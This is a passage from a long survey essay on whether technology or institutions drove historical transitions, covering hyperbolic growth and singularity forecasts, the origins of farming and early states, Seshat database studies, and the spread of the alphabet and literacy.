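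Hanson believed that a few very rare innovations caused the past jumps. He expected the next one to come from machines that replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no single industry is nearly as large. The doubling times are not evidence for or against this economic argument. He acknowledged that economists don't know exactly how or why the Industrial Revolution arose.

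### A smooth curve or a step

Everyone in this debate accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about the thousands of years before it. If Kremer is right, growth should have been speeding up since the first farmers, as population rose. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, perhaps because some barrier fell, growth need not have been speeding up before then.

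Garfinkel argued that the figures fit a one-off change at least as well as a hyperbola, and that the best-grounded series are weak evidence against the hyperbola. His main conclusion was that nobody knows much about premodern growth, but he leaned towards the one-off change because of evidence outside the series. Most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution that way. It was also concentrated in Britain, which produced an extremely large share of the key inventions, while China, with something like thirty times as many people, made negligible technical progress in the same period. Modern growth rates also differ enormously between countries for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, which suggests that bad institutions can hold growth down for decades, and perhaps once did so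 everywhere.

Garfinkel's other candidate for the barrier was energy. Before fossil fuels, nearly all the energy people used came from plants they ate, burned or fed to animals, and they could not transmit a waterwheel's power over long distances. So even a reader who accepts the step still has to choose between a technological and an institutional explanation of it.

Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but he didn't think this favoured a step change in growth. Hanson's three eras need more adjustable numbers than a single hyperbola does, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. After 1500, where the data are best, growth sped up gradually over centuries, and three steady rates fit that pattern badly. Many people find distinct revolutions plausible because of historians' stories, which Christiano considered no more reliable than the population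 guesses Garfinkel had rejected. He conceded that the slow growth of recent decades fits poorly with continuous acceleration.

He also explained how steady processes can produce an apparent jump. Total food is what people forage plus what they farm. If farming expands steadily from a tiny base while foraging stays flat, the total hardly changes for a long time and then begins to climb at farming's rate. A small region that outgrows the rest of the world has the same effect on world output. This weakens Garfinkel's point about Britain, since growth can start in one place and still be smooth within each place, but it doesn't explain why the start came in Britain and not in China.

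Roodman replied that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong claim. In Garfinkel's version of the hypothesis, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so B equals 1. But any B above zero leads to an explosion, and evidence against a B of 1 may not rule out a B of 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, and Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes and that those episodes may all be in the past.

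But he doubted that episodes make a singularity less likely. If each jump shortens the doubling time by a large factor, and each era lasts a similar number of doublings, then each era is shorter than the last. A jump to doubling in days could be followed within days by a jump to doubling in seconds, and the series again reaches infinity at a finite date. Hanson's steps and Roodman's curve then give similar forecasts, and a forecaster who rejects both has to argue that the jumps have stopped.

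### Lists of milestones

Some forecasters count great events instead of people or dollars. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", in which biological and then technological evolution keeps speeding up because the products of each stage help to create the next. As evidence, he used lists of milestones that arrive at ever-shorter intervals.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reprints two lists of turning points. One, associated with Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, has 27 entries, from the first stars to the internet. The other, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Modis has argued that a singularity can't happen, so the people who compiled these lists disagree about what they imply.

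Fourteen of the 27 entries on the Modis–Kurzweil list are cosmic or biological. Of the 13 that concern human activity, about eight are mainly inventions or discoveries, such as stone tools, fire-making and farming. Only one, which covers the rise of democracy and the great ancient religious and ethical teachers, is mainly institutional. The other four combine the two, such as the entry that covers both the invention of zero and the fall of Rome. Panov's list also has 13 entries on human activity. About six are mainly technical, three are mainly institutional (early states with their legal codes, the start of the Middle Ages and the end of the communist bloc) and four are mixed. Another reader might classify several of these differently, especially writing. But a forecaster who uses the Modis–Kurzweil list has largely assumed that inventions make history, so the resulting curve can't be evidence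 for that view.

The choice of events also shapes the curve. The usual method calculates the rate of change as one divided by the gap between successive milestones. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, the later entries are about 4,900, 2,400, 1,400, 540, 225, 100 and 50 years old, so each is very roughly half as old as the one before. Any list with that spacing gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity near the time of writing, because the gaps shrink in proportion to the age of the events. People who know more about recent centuries than remote ones will tend to produce such a list whether or not change is speeding up, so a scholar in 1500 who chose events the same way would have found a singularity near 1500.

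The dates can be doubtful. Bellina and colleagues count the ages back from 2020, which puts the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970, about twenty years too late. The compilers of those ages probably counted from around 2000. If so, the fitted date of the singularity should move about twenty years earlier.

Different data and different end points give the following dates for infinity:

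| Source | Data | Date of infinity | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1–1958 | 2026 | ±5.5 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000–2020 | 2084 | ±0.6 years |
| Roodman, for Open Philanthropy | Output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2047 | ±16 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | Output, 700–2018 | 2048 | ±0.4 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis–Kurzweil milestones | 2058 | ±18 years |
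| Bellina and colleagues | Panov milestones | 2016 | ±3 years |

The two population estimates are 58 years apart, far more than either margin of error allows. The margins cover only the scatter of the data around an assumed curve and don't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. Bellina and colleagues warn against relying on such dates. When they ran their milestone model in separate steps instead of as a continuous curve, it never reached infinity and gave new milestones in about 2045 and 2065, one on either side of the supposed singularity.

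### Why the curves can't identify a cause

Roodman pointed out under Garfinkel's post that economists normally use "technology" for everything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, including its institutions and culture. Kremer's symbol A therefore already includes property law and guild rules as well as ploughs. Roodman thinks institutions could also improve faster in a larger population, because more societies try different arrangements and set examples for one another. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way ideas do. Both views are compatible with the same curve, so a good fit for A doesn't show whether inventions or institutions drove growth.

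The curve also cannot show whether technology drove population growth or population growth drove technology. Von Foerster and his colleagues noticed that the two had kept pace for two thousand years, and remarked that people had either invented what they needed to feed themselves or produced enough people to master their tools.

World totals can also hide the events that matter most to historians. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes observed that any single improvement has a limited effect. Tractors eventually reach every farm, and a government can't cut a tariff below zero. In his view, what looks like one exponential curve is many of these limited gains in close succession, some technical and some institutional. How much each gain adds to the total depends on the size of the sector where it happens. A brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have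 changed the total, because nearly everyone worked in agriculture.

A separate problem is that Hanson's range of 60 to 250 comes from only two jumps. Even if all such jumps were independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the chance that a third would fall between the first two in size is only one in three. Hanson suggested two earlier jumps, in the growth of brains and of the universe, but called them very speculative. Garfinkel thought that, given two past jumps, at least one more should be more likely than not. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show when another jump would happen or what would cause it.

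Regional data may offer more cases to study than the world total does. The radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel collected suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in population growth in different parts of the world. Christiano was skeptical, because the apparent acceleration came at a different time in each region and random fluctuations in steady growth can look much the same. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what people in each region began doing differently before their numbers rose.

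## Farming and early states: archaeology and databases of past societies

Archaeologists can check part of the order of events in the rise of farming, because houses, grinding stones and charred seeds survive. In southwest Asia, one of the places where farming began, people settled down long before they grew crops. At first they stayed in one place but still hunted and gathered. *The economics of early inequality* dates the growth of this settled foraging to between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) dates the spread of domesticated species from about 11,500 years ago.

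So farming did not start settled life in that region. The start of farming itself is harder to date. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes a slow change over several thousand years, which began with people gathering wild cereals. People could have sown wild seed for generations before the plants changed enough for archaeologists to recognise them as domesticated. The order of events therefore depends partly on which of these steps counts as farming.

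### Göbekli Tepe

Göbekli Tepe is a hilltop site in southeastern Turkey where people put up round buildings with carved, T-shaped stone pillars. Popular Archaeology's *Echo from the Past* gives radiocarbon dates of 9500 to 9000 BCE for the earliest structures excavated so far. These dates fall in the Pre-Pottery Neolithic, before people in the region made pottery. Archaeologists divide this age into an earlier A period and a later B period. The first firm evidence of domesticated wheat in southeastern Turkey comes from early in the B period, some centuries after the first pillars.

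Göbekli Tepe may have been a settlement as well as a ritual centre. Klaus Schmidt, who began excavating there in 1995, found monumental buildings but no houses, according to ex oriente's *Platform for Neolithic Radiocarbon Dates*. The lack of houses seemed to support the idea that ritual came first, and that people took up farming to feed the crowds who gathered to build and worship. Later excavators, however, reported what they took to be houses.

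The dates from Göbekli Tepe are good enough to show that people without domesticated crops could organise large building projects, but they can't show that ritual caused farming. Radiocarbon dating measures when a plant or animal died, so old charcoal in a wall can make the wall look older than it is. Archaeologists had dug less than 5 per cent of the site by 2021, and earlier buildings may lie in the rest. The builders ground large amounts of cereal and hunted gazelle between midsummer and autumn, apparently for feasts, since nobody has found large food stores. They may have been sowing some of that cereal, in which case cultivation and ritual developed together there.

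Settlement in the region began before the site did. Benz and colleagues studied more than four metres of deposits at Körtik Tepe, also in southeastern Turkey. In *Methodological implications of new radiocarbon dates*, they argue that people lived there during the Younger Dryas, the cold spell just before the present warm period.

### Farming and property

Foragers depend on knowing how plants and animals live, so ignorance can't explain why farming began so late. It is harder to explain why anyone took it up. Land was plentiful, and according to a Santa Fe Institute account of Bowles's work, the first farmers almost certainly produced no more calories per hour of labour than the foragers they replaced. Bones suggest that early farmers were worse nourished. Rulers can't have forced people to farm, because farming came millennia before governments (Popular Archaeology, *Private property, not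 productivity, precipitated Neolithic agricultural revolution*).

In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), Bowles and Choi proposed that farming and private property depended on each other. Mobile foragers almost certainly shared food as they got it. Suppose that a household puts in effort worth 60 units of food to clear and tend a plot that yields 100. If ten households share the harvest equally, the household that grew it gets 10 and loses 50 overall. If it keeps the whole harvest, it gains 40. When it can't be sure which will happen, it gains on average only if the chance that its neighbours respect its claim is above about 56 per cent.

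A family can watch over a field, a house or a pen of goats, but guarding wild gazelle across a whole territory would take more effort than the meat is worth. Foragers therefore had little reason to adopt either farming or property rights without already having the other.

A better technique alone would not have broken this circle. In the example, seed that raised the harvest to 150 would leave the growers only 15 units after sharing, and the harvest would have to reach 600 before farming was worthwhile. WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) reports that in Bowles and Choi's computer simulation of early hunter-gatherers, farming evolved only in groups that recognised private property. Once farming was established, settled families found children easier to raise and had more of them, so farming groups could grow even if no individual farmer ate better.

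By 2019 Bowles and Choi had a more definite account of how farming and private property began, given that each seemed to require the other. They argued that a few groups of settled foragers already respected private possession, and that these groups became the first farmers. In their account, property came after settled life and was a precondition for farming. What triggered farming is less clear. People domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen regions, all after the climate steadied at the end of the last ice age, so a stable climate was probably another precondition.

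This is one of the better arguments for putting institutions first, but it rests on little direct evidence. Bowles called the idea an informed theory. Bowles and Choi accept that, for the time before written records, signs of property are much harder to find than signs of crops or houses. Their picture of foragers who share everything is based largely on recent foragers. Sharing also insures each family against illness and bad luck, and a group that gave it up would have lost that protection.

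### Cereals and the tax collector

The first states appeared in Mesopotamia and Egypt by about 5,000 years ago, more than 6,000 years after domesticated crops began to spread. The traditional explanation is that farming produced a surplus, which fed people who did not farm, including rulers. But if Malthus was right, better harvests eventually lead to a larger population, which leaves no surplus to tax.

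Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the rise of states depended less on how much food farmers grew than on how easily others could take it. Cereals ripen together and have to be stored, so a tax collector who comes after the harvest finds months of food in one place. Farmers can leave many root crops in the ground until they need them, and the roots rot soon after digging, so there is much less to seize.

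*The Origin of the State* uses data covering several millennia to argue that growing cereals leads to more hierarchy, that fertile land has no similar effect, and that societies living on roots or tubers are about as hierarchical as societies that do not farm. A simple comparison of crops and governments couldn't establish that cereals lead to hierarchy, because a ruler might make his subjects grow grain. It is better to compare places whose natural conditions favour different crops. Mayshar said in the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022) that hierarchy was more likely the more productive cereals were compared with tubers, and he called highly productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty".

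If Mayshar and colleagues are right, the technology of cereal farming made the institution of regular taxation workable, because grain is easy to count and carry away. Those properties have little to do with how much food an hour's work produces, so a forecaster who judges a new technique only by its effect on output would miss this kind of consequence.

*The Origins of States* summarises work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who dispute the importance of grain. They found that crop type did not determine where states arose. In their account, states formed faster in rich environments that people could not easily leave.

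*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) provides more recent support for the grain theory. It combines data on hundreds of societies with a family tree of the world's languages. Neighbouring societies often inherit both their crops and their government from a common ancestor, so counting them as separate cases would exaggerate the evidence. The tree lets researchers estimate how often each trait arose independently, and in what order. In a summary for general readers, *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson report that irrigation and fertiliser were as likely to result from states as to cause them, whereas grain tended to come before states.

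They also found that writing was more likely to arise in societies that already raised taxes, which suggests that officials adopted it to keep tax records. They warn that their causal reading depends on the assumptions of the tree model, and that some of their samples are small. Writing may also have strengthened states. In *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) studied 32 independent political units in Mesopotamia between 3500 and 2900 BCE and linked the adoption of writing to greater state capacity. Taxation may have prompted the first written records, which could then have made larger taxes possible.

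### How Seshat turns history into data

Much of the recent statistical work on early states uses Seshat: Global History Databank. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) describe how they built it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each area, they listed the polity that held it at every century mark from the beginnings of farming (as early as 9600 BCE in some places) to as late as 1900 CE. Research assistants coded 51 facts about each polity, such as its population, whether it had full-time judges and whether it used coins. Historians and archaeologists guided the work and checked the entries.

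The team combined the 51 facts into nine scores. Three cover population, territory and the largest town, and the other six cover government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, money and levels of hierarchy. The team then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between societies. That single sum accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in 414 records. Societies with large populations tended to have judges, roads, writing and money, even on continents that had no contact with one another.

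The result is useful for describing societies, but we can't tell from it whether technology or institutions made them grow. The index combines writing and roads with bureaucrats and courts, and it works because they all rise together. It also defines "complexity" narrowly, leaving out the very intricate marriage rules of some Aboriginal Australian groups.

### Growth in size, then in record-keeping

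Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for an order of events that the single index did not show. They reanalysed the same 414 records, which by their count cover 285 polities, and added the second component. It accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation, but it separates size from record-keeping. A society scores higher on it the more advanced its writing, texts and money are relative to its population and territory.

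As societies became more complex, their average score on this second component fell, then rose, then fell again. Shin and colleagues infer that societies first grow mainly in size, up to a point they call the Scale Threshold. Writing, texts and money then develop faster than size grows, until the society passes an Information Threshold and again grows mainly in size. Upper Egypt in about 3600 BC and Iceland in about AD 1000 were near the first threshold. Japan's Kansai region crossed the second between AD 400 and 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a script modelled on Chinese and a formal law code.

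On this reading, record-keeping limited how large a kingdom could grow. Shin and colleagues also suggest that size created the demand for records. They think native North American societies stayed too small to need writing, and their preferred explanation for this small size is the lack of animals that could carry people or heavy loads. The Inca, who had llamas, built the only American state in the sample to cross the second threshold, and kept records on knotted cords called *quipu*.

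The Inca empire also shows how loose the rule is, because it grew very large with a low score for record-keeping. The sample left out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs. Shin and colleagues drew their main conclusions by inspecting graphs, and they describe the thresholds as porous. *The two types of society* (2020) reports that societies in the Seshat records fall into a simple group and a complex group when sorted with a clustering algorithm. Shin and colleagues warn that the simple group may be partly an accident of when the records for each region begin.

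### Rival causes of large states

A later Seshat study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), tested causes directly by comparing 17 possible drivers in 373 societies across 35 areas. The drivers included irrigation, trade, money, class divisions, religion, farming and warfare. The researchers built the test of timing into their statistics by checking whether each driver in one century helped to predict a society's size, hierarchy and government in the next, after allowing for how complex the society already was. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of drivers.

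Farming and military technology predicted all three outcomes. The strongest driver was the joint arrival of iron and cavalry. Money, markets, irrigation and public works had no reliable additional effect. Information systems had weak positive effects on two of the outcomes, but these could have been due to chance. The grain variable did no better, which counts against Mayshar and colleagues' argument, although that variable recorded only whether a society's staple was a cereal or a root.

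Their equation for size shows how the causes compare:

next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10F + 0.00002Y + 0.16C.

S is the society's present scale. A one-unit rise means a tenfold increase in population, territory and largest town. F is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, Y is the number of years since farming began, and C rises from 0 to 2 as iron and cavalry arrive. An extra tonne per hectare adds 0.10 to the next century's scale, or about 26 per cent to each of the three measures. Five thousand years of farming also add 0.10. Iron and cavalry together add 0.32, which roughly doubles each measure. The effect builds up over several centuries, until the negative S² term stops growth at a new plateau.

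Farming seems to have been a precondition for large states, while cavalry is a better candidate for a trigger. The most common gap between farming and a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres was about 2,000 years, and 23 per cent of the regions that farmed by 500 BCE still had no such state in 1500 CE. Empires of three million square kilometres arose within three or four centuries of cavalry, but even that delay is longer than the time since the Industrial Revolution.

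Turchin and colleagues argue that large states can't have given rise to cavalry, because stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented it. They also point to places where horses or weapons arrived from outside. After Spanish horses reached the Great Plains, the Comanche became the dominant power on the southern plains. In Hawai'i, Kamehameha I obtained Western arms soon after Captain Cook's visit in 1778 and united islands that several chiefs had ruled.

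This is strong evidence that technology can start a political transition, but it is a weaker test of institutions than it appears. None of the 17 drivers measures property rights, courts or limits on rulers. The quality of government appears only as an outcome, except in a side analysis where better government modestly raised farm yields. Turchin and colleagues also use military technology mainly as a sign of how intensely societies fought, so competition between states may have been the deeper cause. Iron and cavalry spread across Eurasia in the same millennium as Greek literacy and early coinage, and the regression's broad scores for information and money may be too crude to separate these changes.

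### The Axial Age and the missing gods

Some scholars see the years from 800 to 200 BCE as an Axial Age, when thinkers in China, India, Iran, Israel and Greece independently arrived at universal ethics and the idea that rulers must answer to a higher law. If so, it would be a major turning point in ideas and institutions that no new machine had caused. Daniel Mullins, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues used Seshat to test the claim in 2018. They found that many of the supposedly new traits had appeared in parts of Africa and Eurasia centuries or even millennia earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a single age of change. This result suggests that forecasters shouldn't treat the great religious teachers as one event with one date, as they do in their lists of milestones.

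Dates for beliefs are much less secure than dates for buildings, and a mistake in handling them led to the retraction of the best-known Seshat paper. In that paper, published in *Nature* in 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported that gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. If so, such gods could not have helped small societies grow into large ones. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. They found that 490 of the 801 entries on these gods, or 61 per cent, were blank, and that the original analysis had counted every blank as a society without such gods.

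Most of the blanks came from small societies without writing, where nobody had recorded what people believed. In Hawai'i, for instance, the first record of the gods dates from the arrival of Europeans, although reconstructions of Polynesian religion suggest that Hawaiians had believed in them long before. Of the 12 regions that Whitehouse and colleagues tested, only one, on the Yellow River in China, had positive evidence that the gods were absent before they were first recorded.

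The order of events depended on those blanks. In the original test, complexity rose faster before the gods appeared than after. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step the data allow, the gods came before the fastest growth. A second problem was that the database gave conquered regions the population of the conquering empire, so the Deccan in India and two other regions jumped from a few thousand people to around 20 million within a century, just before the gods arrived. Without the six regions that got their recorded gods from conquerors or missionaries, the original test showed no clear difference between growth before and after the gods appeared.

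Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper and later published a corrected and expanded version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. They say their main findings still hold. Some of the critics disclosed that they work on a competing database of religious history, but anyone can check the number of blanks.

The same bias could affect many comparisons between technology and institutions. Swords and ploughs leave remains even in societies without writing, but laws, beliefs and claims to land usually leave little trace until somebody writes them down. First recorded dates will therefore tend to place technology too early relative to institutions. Such errors also spread because many researchers share one source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved, and six of them use Seshat.

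## The spread of the alphabet: inscriptions and studies of literacy

An inscription is direct evidence that somebody nearby could write, so the spread of the alphabet is easier to date than the spread of a belief or a property right. But most everyday writing was on papyrus, leather or wax, which decay, so people may have used a script for generations before the date of its earliest surviving inscription.

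People in the Near East wrote for more than a thousand years before anyone used an alphabet. The oldest possible examples of alphabetic writing are short rock inscriptions at Wadi el-Hol in the Egyptian desert and at the turquoise mines of Sinai. Many specialists date the earliest to between about 1900 and 1700 BC, but others prefer later dates. Grantham (2022), in *The Prehistoric Origins of European Economic Integration*, puts the first alphabetic scripts after 1700 BC, probably around 1500 BC. Scribes in the trading ports of Syria and Palestine had to read documents in several foreign scripts, and one hypothesis is that they borrowed signs from these scripts to write the sounds of their own language. By about 1000 BC the Phoenicians, who lived along the coast of modern Lebanon, had settled on an alphabet of 22 consonants.

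Scholars disagree about when the Greeks adopted these letters. Goody and Watt (1963), in *The Consequences of Literacy*, give the usual date of the middle or late eighth century BC, shortly before the earliest Greek inscriptions they knew of. The case for a much earlier date depends on a stone coffin from Byblos in Phoenicia. Its inscription includes letters that the first Greek alphabets lacked, so the Greeks may have borrowed theirs before those letters existed. If the coffin is as old as the potsherds in its tomb, which date from the late thirteenth century BC, the borrowing would be earlier still. But Grantham notes that grave robbers could have left the potsherds, and that the shapes of the letters fit any date from the thirteenth century to the tenth. An early date would also leave centuries with almost no known Greek alphabetic writing.

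### What an alphabet saves the learner

Writing systems differ in what each sign stands for. In a logographic script, such as Chinese, a sign stands for a word or a meaningful part of one. In a syllabary it stands for a syllable, so *ta*, *te* and *ti* each have their own sign. In an alphabet it stands for a single consonant or vowel.

An alphabet needs fewer signs than a syllabary because readers can combine its letters into syllables. A language with 20 consonants and 5 vowels has 100 possible syllables made of one consonant and one vowel. A syllabary needs a sign for each, but an alphabet needs only 25 letters. If syllables can also end in a consonant, as in *tak*, the syllabary needs 2,000 more signs and the alphabet needs no more letters. Syllabaries therefore work best for languages with simple syllables, such as Japanese.

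Phoenician readers had to supply the vowels themselves. Context was usually enough, but not always. Goody and Watt point out that the Hebrew words for "ravens" and "Arabs" have the same consonants, so the biblical text could mean that either one fed the prophet Elijah. Some Semitic letters stood for consonants that Greek didn't need, and the Greeks used those letters for vowels.

Users of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of Mesopotamia, had already dropped most of its signs before the alphabet appeared:

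| Script | Approximate number of signs | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50,000 in all, 3,000 for basic literacy | Goody and Watt |
| Original Sumerian script | More than 2,500 | Grantham |
| Akkadian cuneiform | 1,200 | Grantham |
| Assyrian cuneiform | At least 600 | Goody and Watt |
| Assyrian cuneiform | 150–200 | Grantham |
| Assyrian merchants' letters | 100 | Grantham |
| Alphabet of Ugarit, in Syria | 30 | Grantham |
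| Phoenician | 22 | Goody and Watt |

How much memorising an alphabet saved depends on which figure for Assyrian cuneiform is used. An alphabet of 30 letters removed 95 per cent of the memorising for a learner who needed 600 signs, but spared a merchant who managed with 100 only 70 of them. Grantham considers even such savings trivial next to the two or three thousand characters that a reader of Chinese needs. He also cites research showing that Japanese, Chinese and Western children learned to read at much the same speed, and that syllabaries were easier to learn than alphabets. But modern children have years of school, and someone with only a few evenings to spare might have cared more about the number of signs. Writing by hand is a separate skill, which specialists think takes about ten years to master in any script.

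### The case for the alphabet

Goody and Watt made the best-known argument that easily acquired literacy changed how people thought. They began with how people remember the past without writing. The Tiv of Nigeria used genealogies to settle disputes over rights and duties, and early British administrators wrote these down for use in court. Forty years later the Tiv insisted that the written versions were wrong. As families grew, split and moved, people had adjusted the genealogies to fit, without noticing. In Gonja, in northern Ghana, the legendary founder of the state had seven sons when the story was first written down, one for each division whose chief could become king. Two divisions then disappeared, and in the version told sixty years later, he had five sons.

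Writing makes such adjustments visible. Once Homer's poems were in writing, readers could compare passages, find contradictions and ask which version was true. Within a century or two, Xenophanes had rejected Homer's gods and Hecataeus had called the stories of the Greeks ridiculous. Goody and Watt thought that this habit of comparison contributed much to the separation of history from myth and to the idea of logic. Egypt and Mesopotamia had used writing for far longer, but their scripts were so difficult that only an elite learned them, and that elite had an interest in keeping things as they were. In Athens, by contrast, Solon set up laws for the public to read in about 594 BC. A century later, citizens could exile a politician if 6,000 of them wrote his name on potsherds.

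Olson, a psychologist who once made a similar argument, calls this literacy hypothesis a bold claim. The classicist Havelock (1982) collected two decades of his essays on how the alphabet changed Greek culture. Cole and Cole (2006), in *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, quote his comparison of letters with atoms. Greek atomists divided matter into invisible units, and the alphabet divides speech into units that are hard to pronounce alone. Havelock described both as manifestations of a capacity for abstract analysis. That wording, though, makes the alphabet at least as much a result of abstract thought as a cause of it.

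### Late results, few readers and the case of China

If the alphabet appeared around 1500 BC and the first broadly literate society around 500 BC, the supposed cause came about a thousand years before its effect. The inscriptions from Egypt and Sinai could add several centuries to that gap. Goody and Watt avoided much of this difficulty by reserving the word "alphabet" for scripts that write vowels. By their definition, the Greeks invented the alphabet in the eighth century BC, which reduces the gap to two or three centuries.

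This makes a handful of vowel letters very important, but Goody and Watt gave reasons to doubt that they were. They attributed the slow spread of Semitic writing mainly to the established culture of the societies that adopted it, and only partly to the difficulty of reading it. The Hebrews had no official text of the Torah that anyone could study until about six centuries after they adopted writing. Besides vowel letters, Greece in the eighth century had reviving trade with the East and weak central government, and it later obtained cheap papyrus from Egypt. The Etruscans also wrote with vowels, in letters they had taken from the Greeks, but no comparable burst of philosophy followed, as far as anyone can tell from the few surviving texts.

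Greece did lose writing and then regain it. Officials in the Mycenaean palaces used a syllabary called Linear B, and when the palaces fell around 1200 BC, writing disappeared for some four centuries. Critics of myth appeared after the alphabet, as Goody and Watt would expect. But the palaces had used writing almost only for administration, and the palaces never returned, so the people who used writing changed along with the script.

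It is also unclear whether many Greeks could read. The historian William Harris argued in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that only about 5 to 10 per cent of the population of Attica, the territory of Athens, was literate in the classical period. Grantham reports the common view that a high proportion of free citizens could read. Both could be roughly right, because most of the population were women, children, slaves or resident foreigners, who were not voting citizens. The potsherds don't show how many citizens were literate, because voters may not have written their own. Plutarch tells of an illiterate citizen who asked Aristides, the politician he wanted to exile, to write the name for him.

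The order of events also fits poorly with the claim that writing started Athenian democracy. According to Robb (1994), the main Athenian cultural institutions came to depend completely on writing only in the fourth century BC, but the democracy began near the end of the sixth. He does think writing contributed to the "Greek miracle", which is easier to defend.

A few thousand readers may have been enough for philosophy, but Mesopotamia could produce that many without an alphabet. Grantham cites an estimate that between a sixth and a third of private houses in Babylonia had libraries in the eighth and seventh centuries BC. This is not a literacy rate, since a family could own tablets that only a scribe could read. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a tiny elite knew cuneiform.

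China is a harder case for the strong claim. Goody and Watt thought its script took about twenty years to master fully, and treated it as the extreme example of writing that only a small professional group could use. The anthropologist Kathleen Gough replied in 1968 with evidence from China and India. According to Cole and Cole, she concluded that literacy can be very widespread without an alphabet, and that it doesn't always make societies more democratic or more skeptical of authority. Chinese thinkers of the supposed Axial Age used characters to argue with one another, and officials later used them to govern an empire.

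### Reading without school

Whole societies differ in too many ways for such comparisons to isolate literacy, so some psychologists compared individuals instead. In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to sort pictures and explain their choices. Those who went to school could sort by colour, shape or use and say why, while those who didn't had trouble explaining. Alexander Luria had found similar differences among adults in Central Asia in the early 1930s, though he did not publish his account until the 1970s. But the people who could read had usually also been to school, so nobody could tell whether literacy or schooling had made the difference.

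The Vai of north-western Liberia made it possible to study literacy separately from schooling. They had invented a syllabary for their own language about 150 years earlier and taught it to one another without schools or professional teachers. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports that 20 to 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it. Some Vai had learned Arabic in Quranic schools, and others English in Western-style ones. *An Ethnography of Literacy in a Vai Town* (Smith, 1978) records that a team of psychologists, anthropologists and psycholinguists had been studying the Vai since 1973.

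The team first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included memorising a list, reasoning from syllogisms and sorting figures that differed in size, form and number. The questionnaires asked about anything else that might affect the scores, such as travel or paid work. People with more years of school did better, but the 1978 article reports no significant difference between Vai readers and people who could not read. Cole and Cole later mentioned one exception, that Vai readers were better at sorting figures in more than one way.

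The researchers then tested whether reading makes people better at analysing language. Vai readers were slightly better at explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but they had no general advantage. People who did well on one task were hardly more likely than others to do well on another.

After these disappointing results, the team built new tasks around what Vai readers actually did. They sent and received between one and forty letters a month, and a letter has to make sense to someone who isn't there. So the researchers taught people a board game and asked them to explain it without the board, first face to face and then in a dictated letter. Readers gave much more of the necessary information both times. Vai text has no spaces between words and no marks for tone, so readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. In a listening task, experienced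 readers were best at understanding sentences broken into syllables, but readers had no advantage when the breaks fell between words.

The Vai chose whether to learn the script, and the quicker or keener ones were probably more likely to do so. This would tend to raise the readers' scores, so their lack of a general advantage is fairly convincing. The same bias might explain part of the readers' success with the board game. The study is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read is enough to make people think more abstractly, though it doesn't test the alphabet directly because the Vai script is a syllabary. Most of the effects that psychologists had credited to literacy seem to have come from school.

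Goody had worked with the team in Liberia, and he answered its findings in 1987. He argued that tests of individuals measure only the short-term effects of literacy, and that the larger effects build up over generations as people accumulate texts and find new uses for writing. The objection is reasonable, since the Vai had few books, but it makes his theory harder to test because much else about a society changes over several generations.

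By then Goody was making a more modest claim. In 1968 he had stressed that people often restrict access to books to protect their own power, and had agreed with Gough that literacy was a necessary cause, not a sufficient one. In 1977 he described critical thinkers in societies without writing. The extract in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy* credits literacy with encouraging both criticism and the orthodoxy of the book. Cole and Cole think critics exaggerated his original position, which had included many of these caveats, though they concede that his wording encouraged the misreading. Either way, he now treated literacy as a precondition rather than a trigger. After Gough's evidence from China, the most anyone could defend as a precondition was writing in general, not the alphabet.

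### Credit at sea

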